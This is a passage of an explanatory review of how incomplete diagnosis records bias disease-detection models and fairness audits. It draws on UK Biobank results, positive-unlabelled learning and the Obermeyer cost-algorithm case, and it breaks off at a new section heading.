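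Young and colleagues had earlier used UK Biobank to study diabetes alone, and they counted an abnormal HbA1c or glucose result in general practice as a diagnosis. Under this broader definition, people with undiagnosed diabetes waited a median of 2.2 years for a diagnosis. Jeong and colleagues count only codes and prescriptions, which are also the basis of most training labels.

Recognition also depends on which records a researcher has. When Jeong and colleagues included all UK Biobank participants, many of whom have no linked general practice records, five-year recognition fell to 52% for diabetes, 28% for kidney disease and 19% for anaemia. How often diagnoses are missing also varies between countries. The researchers cite an audit in England and Wales in which 30% of people who met the laboratory criteria for moderate to severe kidney disease had no code for it, close to their own 32%.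 In a study of five other countries, the share of people with moderate disease who had no code ranged from 62% to 96%.

### Who gets recorded

The recording propensity is the probability that a person with a disease-range value already has a prior record, given their features. Jeong and colleagues estimated it from 115 features, including age, sex, and the number of general practice contacts and prescriptions in the past year. If doctors recorded cases at random, people with a high predicted propensity would be no more likely to have a record than people with a low one. For diabetes, the share with a record rose from 20% in the lowest tenth of predicted propensity to 98% in the highest. The AUROC for predicting a prior record was 0.88 for diabetes, 0.70 for kidney disease and 0.67 for anaemia.

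Part of this pattern is reverse causation, since a diagnosis itself leads to more care. People without a prior record give cleaner evidence because none of their earlier contact was follow-up for a recorded diagnosis. Among those in the kidney range, five-year recognition was 60% for people who had a creatinine test in the year before enrolment and 48% for those who didn't. For anaemia, it was 38% with a haemoglobin test and 29% without. Doctors might have ordered some of those tests because they already suspected the disease, so contact with care may not explain the whole difference.

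### More recognition in deprived and non-white groups

In UK Biobank, anaemia was recognised more often in deprived and non-white participants, although researchers usually expect poor access to care to leave more illness undiagnosed in deprived and minority groups. Among people with no prior record, anaemia was recognised within five years in 36% of the most deprived fifth and 25% of the least deprived, and in 44% of non-white and 30% of white participants. The deprived and non-white groups were also more likely to have a record already at enrolment, when 57% of non-white and 36% of white participants with anaemia-range values had one.

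Severity did not explain these gaps. The median shortfall in haemoglobin was about 0.4 g/dL in every group. In a regression adjusted for age, sex and testing in the year before enrolment, adding severity changed the hazard ratio for non-white compared with white participants from 1.50 to 1.56. The ratio for deprivation stayed at about 1.4.

Inherited blood disorders such as thalassaemia and sickle cell disease are more common in non-white participants, and the study counted the codes for these disorders as anaemia. Removing these codes only reduced the ethnic difference from 14 to 11 percentage points. Doctors may look harder for anaemia in groups where they expect to find it, or may see these patients more often for other reasons. Jeong and colleagues can't tell from their data which explanation is right, or whether these groups were recognised earlier in the course of the disease.

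Records alone could easily have hidden the result. *Prevalence and patterns of testing for anaemia in primary care in England* used the records of 14.2 million people and found higher rates of anaemia among Black and Asian people and in deprived areas. Those rates can't show whether anaemia was more common in these groups or they were tested more.

Deprived participants again had their diabetes recognised faster after adjustment, but non-white participants had theirs recognised more slowly (hazard ratio 0.80). Adding severity to the adjustment moved this hazard ratio to 0.88 (confidence interval 0.73 to 1.05), so there may be no true difference. The speed of recognition for kidney disease did not clearly differ by deprivation or ethnicity.

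A developer who guesses the direction of the bias can therefore make it worse. Suppose that 10% of white people and 10% of non-white people are anaemic, and that the records contain 36% of the white cases and 57% of the non-white ones, as they did at enrolment. Recorded prevalence is then 3.6% and 5.7%. A developer who assumes that doctors miss more cases in non-white people, and so swaps the 36% and 57%, will adjust these figures to about 6% and 16%. This widens the false difference between two groups with the same true prevalence. Methods that compare everyone with a well-diagnosed reference group, such as the hidden Markov model that Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues used for kidney disease, would have a similar problem if they took white people in affluent areas as the reference for anaemia.

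### Training on diagnoses or on blood tests

Jeong and colleagues next measured how much incomplete labels harm a model's performance in case finding, which means choosing which people without a diagnosis to test. They used gradient boosting, a method that adds together many small decision trees, and gave every model the same 627 features from before enrolment. The models differed only in their training labels and in which people were included in training. The researchers then ranked participants who had no prior diagnosis record and were not in the training data, and counted the disease-range values among the 10% with the highest scores.

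The table shows cases found per 1,000 people tested. The random testing figures come from the share of participants with no recorded diagnosis who had a disease-range value.

| Training label | Diabetes | Kidney disease | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random testing) | 7.5 | 3.7 | 30 |
| Recorded diagnosis | 15.2 | 13.2 | 64.7 |
| Recorded diagnosis or disease-range value | 18.9 | 14.3 | 76.3 |
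| Diagnosis recorded in the next five years | 20.8 | 15.5 | 67.7 |
| Disease-range value | 20.5 | 17.1 | 91.6 |

Models trained on recorded diagnoses found 26% fewer cases of diabetes, 23% fewer of kidney disease and 29% fewer of anaemia than models trained on the blood tests. They were still much better than random testing.

Wrong labels account for only part of the gap, because the blood-test models trained only on people without a prior record, while the recorded-diagnosis models trained on everyone. The third row of the table shows the effect of correcting the labels without changing the training population, and by that comparison the loss is 8% to 20%. Much of the rest probably arises because a model trained on everyone learns from the repeat prescriptions and check-ups that follow a diagnosis, which the undiagnosed people it is meant to find have not had.

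The model trained on diagnoses also missed cases that were not borderline. It found 48% fewer people with haemoglobin below 11 g/dL than the model trained on blood tests, and 32% fewer people with an HbA1c of at least 53 mmol/mol. Logistic regression, a simpler method, gave similar gaps for diabetes and anaemia. For kidney disease, a gap appeared only after the researchers removed 512 columns of diagnosis and other codes, which had made the model trained on blood tests fit poorly.

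Removing both the codes and the counts of healthcare use narrowed the gaps to between 8% and 13%, mostly because the blood-test models got worse. Information about visits helps a model when its labels are accurate, so deleting it is a poor way to deal with inaccurate labels.

### Whom the models choose

The training label also changed who was selected. The table shows sensitivity in several groups when the same number of people are tested.

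| | Trained on recorded diagnoses | Trained on blood tests |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, white | 18% | 18% |
| Diabetes, non-white | 32% | 89% |
| Anaemia, white | 18% | 28% |
| Anaemia, non-white | 55% | 58% |
| Anaemia, men | 12% | 23% |
| Anaemia, under 55 | 25% | 43% |

For diabetes, the whole improvement came from non-white participants. Among the 157 with a diabetes-range value but no recorded diagnosis, the share found rose from 32% to 89%, or about 88 more people.

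The model achieved this by selecting for testing 74% of non-white participants without a recorded diagnosis, up from 26%. About 3.1% of those it selected had a diabetes-range value, compared with 2.6% of the whole group. It was therefore only slightly better than testing every non-white person, and seems to have gained mainly by giving the whole group higher scores, much like the race adjustment in the colorectal cancer study. It may still be a sensible use of tests, because only 0.7% of white participants without a recorded diagnosis had a diabetes-range value.

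Diagnosis records of anaemia are more complete for the non-white minority than for white people. The model trained on diagnoses already found 55% of cases among non-white people but only 18% among white people, and better labels mostly helped white people, men and young people.

### Later diagnoses as the yardstick

A hospital without enrolment blood tests would normally judge a model by whether the people it flags are diagnosed later. Jeong and colleagues scored their anaemia models against both later diagnoses and enrolment blood tests. The table gives the AUROC for each.

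| Anaemia model trained on | Low haemoglobin at enrolment | Anaemia recorded within five years |
|---|---|---|
| Disease-range value | 0.710 | 0.634 |
| Recorded diagnosis or disease-range value | 0.678 | 0.648 |
| Recorded diagnosis | 0.655 | 0.642 |
| Diagnosis recorded in the next five years | 0.628 | 0.696 |

When the researchers scored the models against later diagnoses, the model that was worst at detecting existing anaemia ranked first and the best ranked last. A hospital that chose by this score would pick a model that finds 67.7 cases per 1,000 tests over one that finds 91.6.

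Scoring a model against blood tests at enrolment gives a different result from scoring it against later diagnoses because the two methods count different people as cases. Of participants with low haemoglobin and no prior record of anaemia, 69% had no diagnosis within five years. Scoring against later diagnoses counts them as healthy, so a model that ranks them highly gets a lower score. About 9,200 people without a prior record received their first anaemia code or prescription within five years, but only about 15% of them had low haemoglobin at enrolment. The rest may have become anaemic later, or had a code for some other reason. A model trained on later diagnoses learns to predict both who will become anaemic and whose anaemia a doctor will record, and scoring it against later diagnoses rewards both. Predicting future anaemia is a legitimate aim, but it differs from finding people who are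 anaemic now.

Later diagnoses were a much better measure of diabetes, which doctors record quickly. The model trained on them found as many cases as the one trained on blood tests. But here too, using later diagnoses blurs the difference between detecting existing disease and predicting new disease. Of the people whose first diabetes record came within a year of enrolment, 48% already had a diabetes-range HbA1c when they enrolled. Over two years, the share was about 40%. If the same holds in the US, the All of Us model that "predicted" new diabetes within two years was often detecting diabetes that patients already had.

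### Learning from positive and unlabelled data

Most developers can't test everyone for the disease. Positive-unlabelled learning, a branch of machine learning, tries to train models using only recorded diagnoses. It treats people with a diagnosis as positive and everyone else as unlabelled, a mixture of healthy people and undiagnosed cases.

Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, start from the simplest assumption, which is that every ill person has the same chance, c, of having a recorded diagnosis. Then

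P(recorded | X) = c × P(ill | X)

so a developer can train an ordinary model on recorded diagnoses and divide its predictions by c. If c is 0.4, a predicted 8% chance of a diagnosis becomes a 20% chance of disease. The ranking stays the same, so a model for choosing the top 10% would need no correction at all.

In practice c is unknown, so Elkan and Noto estimate it by averaging the model's scores among people with a recorded diagnosis. This is exact only if those people's features make the disease certain. If their features imply a 50% chance of disease on average, the estimate is half the true c, and the corrected risks are twice as high as they should be. Elkan and Noto used their method to find missing entries in a protein database, where the evidence can be much clearer than the early signs of diabetes.

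The larger problem is that c is seldom constant, because some ill people see doctors far more often than others. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) lets the chance that an ill person is labelled vary with their features, and calls this chance the propensity score. If the propensity score is 0.25, each recorded case represents four real ones, three of them unlabelled. The method counts the recorded case as positive with a weight of 4, then adds a negative copy with a weight of −3 to cancel the three unlabelled cases, which would otherwise count as healthy.

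This works if the propensities are known, but they can't be determined from records alone, as the earlier example of 4% and 8% showed. Bekker and colleagues address this by assuming that the propensity depends on fewer features than the disease does. That is hard to defend for health records, where age and other illnesses affect both. *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?* (2026) includes a similar warning that the two are hard to separate when the features behind them are correlated.

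*Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) describes another option, which is to assume that the more clearly ill a person looks, the more likely they are to have a label. The model then still ranks people correctly, even though the propensity varies. This assumption holds only partly for anaemia in UK Biobank. Recognition rose with severity, but among people with similar haemoglobin it also differed by deprivation, ethnicity and earlier testing.

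A third approach uses figures from outside the records. Tran, Fu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Fair positive unlabeled learning for predicting undiagnosed Alzheimer's disease*, using records from the University of California, Los Angeles. About 4% to 6% of each ethnic group had a recorded diagnosis, well below other studies' estimates of true prevalence.

| | Recorded | Estimated prevalence | Implied share recorded |
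|---|---|---|---|
| White | 4.3% | 10% | 43% |
| Black | 5.8% | 18.6% | 31% |
| Hispanic | 4.3% | 14% | 31% |
| East Asian | 3.9% | 7.4% | 53% |

The method adds likely cases to the training labels until each group reaches its estimated prevalence. Sensitivity was 0.77 to 0.81 across the four groups, compared with 0.39 to 0.53 for ordinary models. However, the test cases included people identified from related diagnoses and medicines, which also depend on seeing a doctor.

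Genetic risk is a more independent check because it doesn't depend on visits. Patients the model flagged had higher genetic risk scores than unflagged patients in every group except Black patients, for whom the correction was largest. The approach also sets the size and direction of underdiagnosis in advance. That may be right for Alzheimer's disease, which has prevalence studies to draw on, but the same assumption about who is underdiagnosed would have been wrong for anaemia in UK Biobank.

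### Correcting with a measured propensity

Because Jeong and colleagues had blood tests for everyone, they could estimate c for each kind of person without such assumptions. Here c is the chance of a prior record among people who have either a record or a disease-range value. If g is the model's predicted chance of a recorded diagnosis, the chance that someone without a record is an undiagnosed case is

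g × (1 − c) ÷ (c × (1 − g))

For example, suppose two people have no recorded diagnosis. The first sees doctors often and has a 10% predicted chance of a recorded diagnosis (g) and a 90% chance of being diagnosed if they have the disease (c). The second seldom sees doctors, and has a g of 5% and a c of 25%. A model trained on diagnoses ranks the first person higher. But the formula gives the first person a 1.2% chance of being an undiagnosed case and the second a 16% chance, because if the first person had the disease, doctors would probably have found it already.

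The table shows the cases found per 1,000 tests with logistic regression on the 115 features.

| | Recorded diagnosis | Recorded diagnosis, corrected | Blood tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 15.6 | 18.2 | 20.5 |
| Kidney disease | 14.3 | 16.9 | 17.2 |
| Anaemia | 56.8 | 74.1 | 73.3 |

The correction recovered all of the loss for anaemia, nearly all of it for kidney disease and about half of it for diabetes. With gradient boosting, the correction still helped for kidney disease and anaemia but made no clear difference for diabetes.

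Estimating c requires the blood tests that the correction is meant to replace. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with test results for a random tenth of the training participants, roughly 14,000 people. For diabetes and kidney disease, training directly on those results worked as well as the correction, and for anaemia it worked better. A hospital that can afford to test a random sample of patients might as well use the results as labels.

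### Single tests, HbA1c and volunteers

A single abnormal blood test may reflect a temporary change. UK Biobank remeasured some participants in 2012 and 2013. Among those who still had no diagnosis record, 70% of people first measured in the kidney disease range were still in it, compared with 43% for diabetes (based on only 23 people) and 26% for anaemia. These percentages exclude people diagnosed in the meantime, who probably had lasting disease. Still, some of the 62% of anaemia cases with no diagnosis record must have been temporary. The gaps between models were wider at stricter thresholds, which suggests that temporary cases don't explain the main result.

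Jeong and colleagues note that HbA1c tends to be higher in South Asian and Black people than in white people with the same blood sugar. Among non-white participants with an unrecorded diabetes-range value, 59% were within 5 mmol/mol of the threshold, so a small upward shift could account for many of them. Some of the 89% sensitivity may therefore come from finding people whose blood sugar is lower than their HbA1c suggests.

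A label from a blood test doesn't depend on how often someone visits a doctor, but it can still be wrong more often in one group than another. *Undiagnosed G6PD deficiency in Black and Asian individuals is prevalent* (Martin, Samuel and colleagues, 2025) reports that about one in seven Black men in UK Biobank carries a gene variant that shortens the life of red blood cells. The variant lowers HbA1c by about 0.9 percentage points while barely changing glucose. Among men diagnosed with diabetes since 2011, when HbA1c became the routine test, carriers were on average 4.1 years older at diagnosis than other men (confidence interval 0.6 to 7.7 years). The HbA1c test at enrolment would miss diabetes in carriers just as their doctors did.

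UK Biobank participants are also unrepresentative of the UK population. Fry, Littlejohns and colleagues (2017) report in *Comparison of Sociodemographic and Health-Related Characteristics of UK Biobank Participants* that 5.5% of the people invited took part, and that participants were less deprived and less likely to smoke than the general population. According to *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering*, 4.4% of participants described their health as poor, compared with 9.3% of eligible people in the census.

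UK Biobank participants' records may be more complete than most. ONS's *Risk factors for pre-diabetes and undiagnosed type 2 diabetes in England* (2024), based on a household survey that takes blood samples, estimates that 30% of adults with type 2 diabetes are undiagnosed, compared with 19% without a record in UK Biobank. The survey also includes people under 40, who are more often undiagnosed. Among people with diabetes, the undiagnosed share was similar for Black and Asian people and for everyone else. But because diabetes is more common among Black and Asian people, 5% of all people in that group had undiagnosed diabetes, compared with 2% of others.

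Volunteering could also have produced part of the anaemia result. People from deprived areas who accept an invitation to a research study may be more willing to see a doctor than their neighbours. If so, anaemia would be recognised more often among deprived participants than among deprived people in general, and the gap in their favour might shrink or reverse outside the study. A household survey that took blood and followed people's general practice records could test this.

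## Auditing a diagnosis model when groups differ in visits

An audit checks whether a model's errors or scores differ between demographic groups. To measure errors, the auditor needs evidence of who is ill. Few hospitals have blood tests for every patient, as UK Biobank does for its participants, so most auditors use recorded diagnoses. Because diagnoses are less complete for groups that visit less, an auditor can conclude that a model works equally well for two groups when it misses far more ill people in one of them.

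### Sensitivity against the record and against the truth

In this example, two groups of 10,000 people each have 1,000 true cases of a disease. The records contain 740 of the cases in group one and 360 in group two, the same shares as in the earlier example for people who make six visits and two visits. The model flags 80% of the recorded cases but only 20% of the unrecorded ones, because undiagnosed people tend to have fewer codes and test results for it to use. It also flags 5% of healthy people in both groups.

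| | Group one | Group two |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded cases flagged | 592 of 740 | 288 of 360 |
| Unrecorded cases flagged | 52 of 260 | 128 of 640 |
| Sensitivity against the record | 80% | 80% |
| Sensitivity against the truth | 64% | 42% |
| Share of flagged people with a recorded diagnosis | 54% | 33% |
| Share of flagged people who are ill | 59% | 48% |

An auditor who relies on the record will report a sensitivity of 80% in both groups. In fact the model misses 356 ill people in group one and 584 in group two. The size of the hidden gap is

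(0.74 − 0.36) × (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.23

The first bracket is the difference in how complete the two groups' records are. The second is how much better the model is at finding recorded cases than unrecorded ones. If either were zero, the true sensitivities would be equal. The auditor can't work out either number from recorded diagnoses alone, so finding the true gap takes information from elsewhere.

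Unrecorded cases also make the model seem to raise too many false alarms in group two. Only 33% of the people flagged in that group have a recorded diagnosis, against 54% in group one, but 128 of the apparent false alarms in group two are real cases that no clinician has recorded. If a hospital responded to these figures by raising the cut-off for group two, it would find even fewer of that group's ill members.

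### Comparing people who visit equally often

Comparing patients with similar numbers of visits can make groups with the same disease rate look different. In a second example, the disease again affects 10% of each group. In group one, 80% of ill people and 40% of healthy people visit frequently. In group two, 40% of ill people and 10% of healthy people do. Among frequent visitors, therefore, about 18% of group one and 31% of group two are ill.

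| | Group one | Group two |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent visitors: ill | 800 | 400 |
| Frequent visitors: healthy | 3,600 | 900 |
| Prevalence among frequent visitors | 18% | 31% |
| Infrequent visitors: ill | 200 | 600 |
| Infrequent visitors: healthy | 5,400 | 8,100 |
| Prevalence among infrequent visitors | 3.6% | 6.9% |

Group two now looks sicker among both frequent and infrequent visitors. Group one has 3,100 more frequent visitors than group two, and 13% of those extra people are ill. That is lower than the prevalence among all of group one's frequent visitors but higher than the prevalence among its infrequent ones. In group two, the equivalent people count as infrequent visitors, which raises the prevalence in both categories.

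A regression that adjusts for visit frequency gives the same false result. In both visit categories, the odds of disease are exactly twice as high in group two as in group one, so the adjusted odds ratio is 2.0 even though the groups have the same prevalence. Matching people one to one on visit frequency produces 6,900 pairs, in which 6.3% of people from group one and 11.4% of people from group two are ill. The bias is stronger than typical M-bias because illness and group both affect visits directly.

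The same comparison is useful for checking calibration. Suppose a model's only input is whether each person visits frequently, and its training data contain equal numbers from each group. It will give frequent visitors a risk of 21% and infrequent visitors 5.6%, and both figures are too low for group two. Its average prediction is 12.4% for group one and 7.6% for group two, although the true risk is 10% for both. This is the error that Chiang and colleagues' theorem about visit frequency predicts. An auditor who compares the groups within each visit category will correctly find that the model underestimates risk in group two, but would be wrong to conclude that group two has more disease overall.

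### The question each method answers

| Method | Question it answers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted gap | Does the model miss more ill people in one group? | Doesn't show why, and recorded diagnoses can hide the gap |
| Stratifying or matching on visits | Does the model work differently for people who visit equally often? | Visits are a collider, and the comparison removes differences in access |
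| Regression adjustment | Does a gap remain with visits and other factors held equal? | Same as above, and the result depends on the form of the regression |
| Path-specific decomposition | How much of the gap runs through visits? | Needs a correct causal graph and a measure of true illness |
| Chart review of a random sample | How much does the gap change once reviewers find uncoded diagnoses? | Can't find illness that nobody looked for |
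| Independent test of a random sample | How many ill people does the model miss, including those no doctor has tested? | Expensive, and the test may itself be less accurate in one group |

The methods can give different results for the same model and all be correct. In the second example, suppose the model flags 75% of ill frequent visitors and 20% of ill infrequent visitors, whichever group they belong to. Its sensitivity is then 64% in group one (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.20) and 42% in group two (0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.20), much as in the first example. This gap of 22 percentage points disappears if the auditor stratifies by visits.

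### Splitting the gap by pathway

Because visits are a mediator, adjusting for them removes part of what the auditor set out to measure. Ou, He and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Racial Disparities in Healthcare Expenditures via Mediator Distribution Shifts*, criticise regression studies of disparities for often treating mediators as confounders. They instead ask how much a gap would shrink if two groups had the same distribution of a mediator.

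One study examined gaps in yearly healthcare spending between racial and ethnic groups using MEPS, a US household survey, with 20,789 adults in 2009 and 19,508 in 2016. It first adjusted the groups to have the same mix of age, sex, region, marital status and family poverty, then calculated how much of the remaining gap came from differences in each mediator. The largest gap was between White and Hispanic people. Socioeconomic status and health contributed most to the gaps, insurance mattered particularly for Hispanic people, and smoking and exercise contributed little. Some of the gap remained unexplained, especially in comparisons with White people. Because spending requires contact with health services, these results give some indication of why groups differ in visits.

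The same reasoning applies to an audit. Suppose the model in the second example is less accurate for frequent visitors in group two, flagging only 65% of those who are ill. Its sensitivity in group two falls to 38%, 26 points below group one. If group two had group one's pattern of visits, the model's sensitivity there would be 56%. So the difference in visits accounts for 18 points of the gap, and 8 points remain.

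The split also depends on where the calculation starts. Giving group one group two's visits instead lowers its sensitivity from 64% to 42%, which attributes 22 points to visits and leaves 4. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because extra visits help the model more in group one. An auditor should report both.

Zhang, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Path-specific effects for pulse-oximetry guided decisions in critical care*, work through a medical example with several mediators. A pulse oximeter, a device that estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood, tends to read too high for people with dark skin, so staff may underestimate how much help a Black patient needs with breathing. The researchers wanted to know how much this affects the use of invasive ventilation, apart from any other effects of race. They estimated the effect as

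average outcome for Black patients − average outcome if the same patients had the oxygen readings of White patients with the same history and other measurements

They calculated the second term as

Σ E[Y | Black, w, v, z] × P(v | White, w, z) × P(w | Black, z) × P(z)

Here z is what was known before admission, v is the oxygen readings, w is the other measurements taken after admission, and Y is the outcome. Only the distribution of v comes from White patients. The sum is over all combinations of z, w and v.

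In two large intensive care datasets, the oximeter pathway had little effect on how many patients received invasive ventilation, contrary to earlier research. It had a clearer effect on how long ventilation lasted, and the size of that effect differed between the datasets.

In an audit, v in this formula would be the number of visits and Y would be whether the model flags an ill person. The method assumes that nothing unmeasured affects both v and Y. This is doubtful for visits, because people with severe disease see doctors more often and the model also finds severe disease more easily. The calculated effect of visits may therefore partly be an effect of severity.

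Data alone can't show which causal graph is right, because different graphs can produce identical data, as Kusner and Loftus (2020) point out in a comment article reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's course reader *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*. They recommend testing how far the conclusions change under different assumptions about whatever isn't measured. For instance, an auditor could assume that, among ill patients, frequent visitors are somewhat sicker than infrequent ones, and recalculate the split for several sizes of that difference.

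The decomposition also requires data on who is truly ill. In the first example, sensitivity measured against recorded diagnoses is 80% in both groups, so there is no gap to decompose.

### Checking a random sample

Finding out who is truly ill requires chart review, in which clinicians read patients' full records, or a test that doesn't depend on the record. The sample has to include people without a diagnosis and people whom the model didn't flag, because an ordinary audit misses those cases.

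Chart review can recover diagnoses that appear in the notes or laboratory results but have no code, though it can't recover diabetes in someone who has never had a glucose test. If reviewers found half of the unrecorded cases in each group of the first example, measured sensitivity would be 71% in group one and 52% in group two, compared with true figures of 64% and 42%. Most of the gap would still be visible. But reviewers would probably find a smaller share of the unrecorded cases in group two, whose charts contain less, and this would narrow the measured gap further.

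The sample also has to be large. If 10% of people have the disease and clinicians review 1,000 random people from each group, about 100 in each will be ill, and the 95% confidence interval for the 23-point gap will run from about 9 to 36 points. If only 1% have the disease, each group will have about ten cases and the margin of error will be about ±43 points.

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) point out in *KAISEN* that a clean audit result can mean that there is no gap, that the auditor examined the wrong features or that a group was too small for the test to detect a gap, and that the printed output looks the same in each case. They tested an audit procedure on synthetic patients with built-in sources of bias. Its diagnostic tool identified the source in all 144 controlled cases. Given the wrong list of proxy features, however, the tool failed without warning in all 48 cases where the model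 itself was the source of the gap. Similarly, an auditor who looks for bias in insurance codes could miss bias that arises from the number of laboratory tests.

Reviewing charts is slow. According to Gao and Gronsbell (2026), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, labelling one discharge summary can take up to ten minutes, and often several clinicians have to agree. At ten minutes each, one reader would need about 333 hours for 2,000 summaries. Gao and Gronsbell developed an estimator called Infairness that combines a small reviewed sample with the hospital's much larger set of unreviewed patients:

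1. Draw patients at random and have clinicians review them.
2. Within each group, use the reviewed patients to estimate the probability of disease given the model's score, whether it flagged the person, and any other useful information.
3. Apply these probabilities to all the unreviewed patients in the group.
4. Divide the expected number of ill people among those flagged by the expected number of ill people in the group.

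In the first example, the model flags 866 people in group two and doesn't flag the other 9,134. Suppose the review shows that 48% of the flagged people and 6.4% of the others are ill. The expected number of cases is then 416 among the flagged people and about 584 among the others, so the sensitivity is 42%.

The number of people the model flags is known exactly, so only the probabilities depend on the reviewed sample. Information that predicts illness well makes those probabilities more precise. As long as step 2 includes the score and the flag, the estimate approaches the right answer in large samples even if the formula for the probabilities is wrong. Gao and Gronsbell contrast this with an earlier method that can give precise but incorrect results when its assumptions fail.

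In two audits, one of health records and one of medical images, Infairness roughly halved the variance of the estimates compared with using the reviewed data alone. Doubling the number of reviewed charts would have about the same effect. In the example of 1,000 people from each group, a reduction of that size would narrow the confidence interval to about 13 to 32 points.

The estimator assumes that the reviewed patients are a random sample. Many hospitals already have reviewed charts, but often for patients whom someone suspected of having the disease. Using those charts would reintroduce the bias from selective testing, and the larger unreviewed dataset would make the biased estimate look more certain. Errors in the reviewers' labels also carry over into the estimate, so it can't account for diabetes that left no trace in the chart.

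### Should an audit adjust for access?

Suppose an auditor establishes that a model detects 64% of ill people in one group and 42% in the other, and that the gap arises entirely from differences in healthcare visits. Some would call this a problem with access to care and say that a fair audit of the model should remove it.

One reason to adjust for visit frequency is practical. If the model works equally well for people who visit equally often, retraining it may achieve less than longer clinic hours or help with transport, and the hospital can't tell from an unadjusted figure which to do. Judging institutions by that figure can also penalise the wrong one. A clinic that takes uninsured patients will have sparser records than one that turns them away, so its model may show a larger gap even though the clinic does more for those patients.

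Another reason is that not every difference in visits is unfair. Ou and colleagues explain that the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, defined a disparity as a difference in treatment that patients' health conditions and preferences don't justify. If one group has fewer visits because it is younger or its members prefer fewer check-ups, an auditor can reasonably allow for that.

The same definition supports the opposite view, because being uninsured or losing a day's pay to attend an appointment is neither a health condition nor a preference. A gap caused by either counts as a disparity, and adjusting for visits would remove it from the audit. Preferences are also harder to separate from access than the definition suggests. Someone who avoids doctors because one dismissed their symptoms ten years ago has a preference that the health system helped to create.

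An adjusted figure that shows no gap between groups does not help the ill people whom the model misses. If a hospital uses the model to decide whom to test, those people may also get fewer tests. Developers can partly compensate for unequal access to care. Blood-test labels in UK Biobank and patients' own reports in All of Us both helped models find more cases.

It seems better to report the unadjusted gap among equally ill people first, because patients experience that gap and because adjusting for visits can't remove the effect of access alone, since visits also depend on need. The auditor can then adjust for age and severity, where good measures exist, and use a decomposition to show how much of the remaining gap arises through differences in visits. Reporting only the adjusted figure would hide the 228 additional ill people whom the model misses in group two. How far a hospital is responsible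 for people who seldom come is partly a moral question.

### An audit of an algorithm that predicted cost

The best-known audit of this kind used measures of health that differed from the model's training label. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined commercial software that American health systems use to choose patients for high-risk care management. According to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, these programmes give chronically ill people access to specially trained nurses and extra primary care appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply tools of this type to about 200 million people in the United States each year.

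The algorithm gave each patient a risk score by predicting their healthcare costs. It automatically identified patients at or above the 97th percentile for the programme, while those from the 55th to the 96th could be enrolled depending on their doctor's input. Cost data are easy to obtain and sick people usually cost more, but a person who never sees a doctor costs almost nothing, however ill they are.

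Researchers who study commercial algorithms usually can't see the training data, the prediction target or the scores. Obermeyer and colleagues had all three, so they could compare the health of patients of different races who had the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients. Black patients' illnesses were also less well controlled than those of White patients with the same score, as measured by biomarkers such as blood pressure and HbA1c.

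The cause was the label. Less money was spent on Black patients than on White patients because Black patients had less access to care. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024) revisits the case and describes the mechanism as one of utilisation, in which White people are more likely to seek treatment than equally sick people from racial minorities and therefore cost more.

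*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) notes that the original predictions of cost were equally good for Black and White patients, so an audit against the training label, cost, would have found nothing wrong. This is a real case comparable to a hypothetical diagnosis model with a sensitivity of 80% in both groups.

Obermeyer and colleagues also estimated that giving equally ill patients an equal chance of selection would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

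The chronic illness figures also come from health records, so a patient who seldom visits will have fewer recorded illnesses as well as lower costs. If the records contained 80% of White patients' chronic illnesses and 70% of Black patients', the 26% more illnesses recorded for Black patients would be a true difference of 44%. If the shares were reversed, the true difference would be 10%. Unequal access to care would suggest that Black patients' records are less complete, which would make the reported gap too small. However, that direction can't be taken for granted, because in the UK Biobank anaemia results, records were more complete for non-white participants.

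Biomarkers don't depend on diagnosis codes, but selective testing could exaggerate the difference, as it could for BNP in New York. Blood pressure is less vulnerable because staff measure it at many appointments. Illness counts and biomarkers are open to different errors, so finding that Black patients were sicker on both measures is more convincing than either result alone.

The audit covered one algorithm at one academic medical centre, as *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (2026) points out, and its figures may not apply elsewhere. The same article reports that Obermeyer and colleagues later developed a corrected version of the algorithm that was fairer and more accurate.

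### After the cost audit

Later research has looked for ways to detect a biased label before anyone deploys a model. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* tested a tool called AEquity on the same cost problem. The study used 1,024 patients, half Black and half White, each labelled in three ways: by total costs, avoidable costs and number of active chronic conditions. The sample was only 3% of the available data, but it was enough for the tool to identify which label produced the least racial bias. A hospital could therefore compare candidate labels using little data. All three labels depend on visits to some degree, however, so even the least biased one could still be a poor choice.

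Medicaid risk models show how hard it is to avoid relying on utilisation. One recent model used data on 10 million patients from 26 states and Washington, DC. Its main outcome was whether, in the following six months, a patient would have an emergency visit for a non-emergency problem or a hospital stay that good primary care might have prevented. The standard cost-based approach had a lower sensitivity for Black patients than for White patients. The new model reversed this, with a sensitivity of 9.7% for Black patients and 8.9% for White patients, but 6.5% for Hispanic patients. These figures are low partly because the model flagged very few people.

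An emergency visit is a closer measure of illness than a bill, but someone who needs care and stays at home counts as low-risk under both labels. Part of the improvement may also come from choosing a type of care that Black patients use more, which would make the comparison with White patients look better even if the model did not find equally ill people equally well. Checking the model against blood tests or blood pressure readings, as in the 2019 audit, would help to distinguish these possibilities.

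How much progress the industry has made since the 2019 study remains an open question. The health policy organisation KFF discussed it with Obermeyer in *Is AI (Still) Biased?*, a podcast interview released in June 2026.

### When race is recorded late or never

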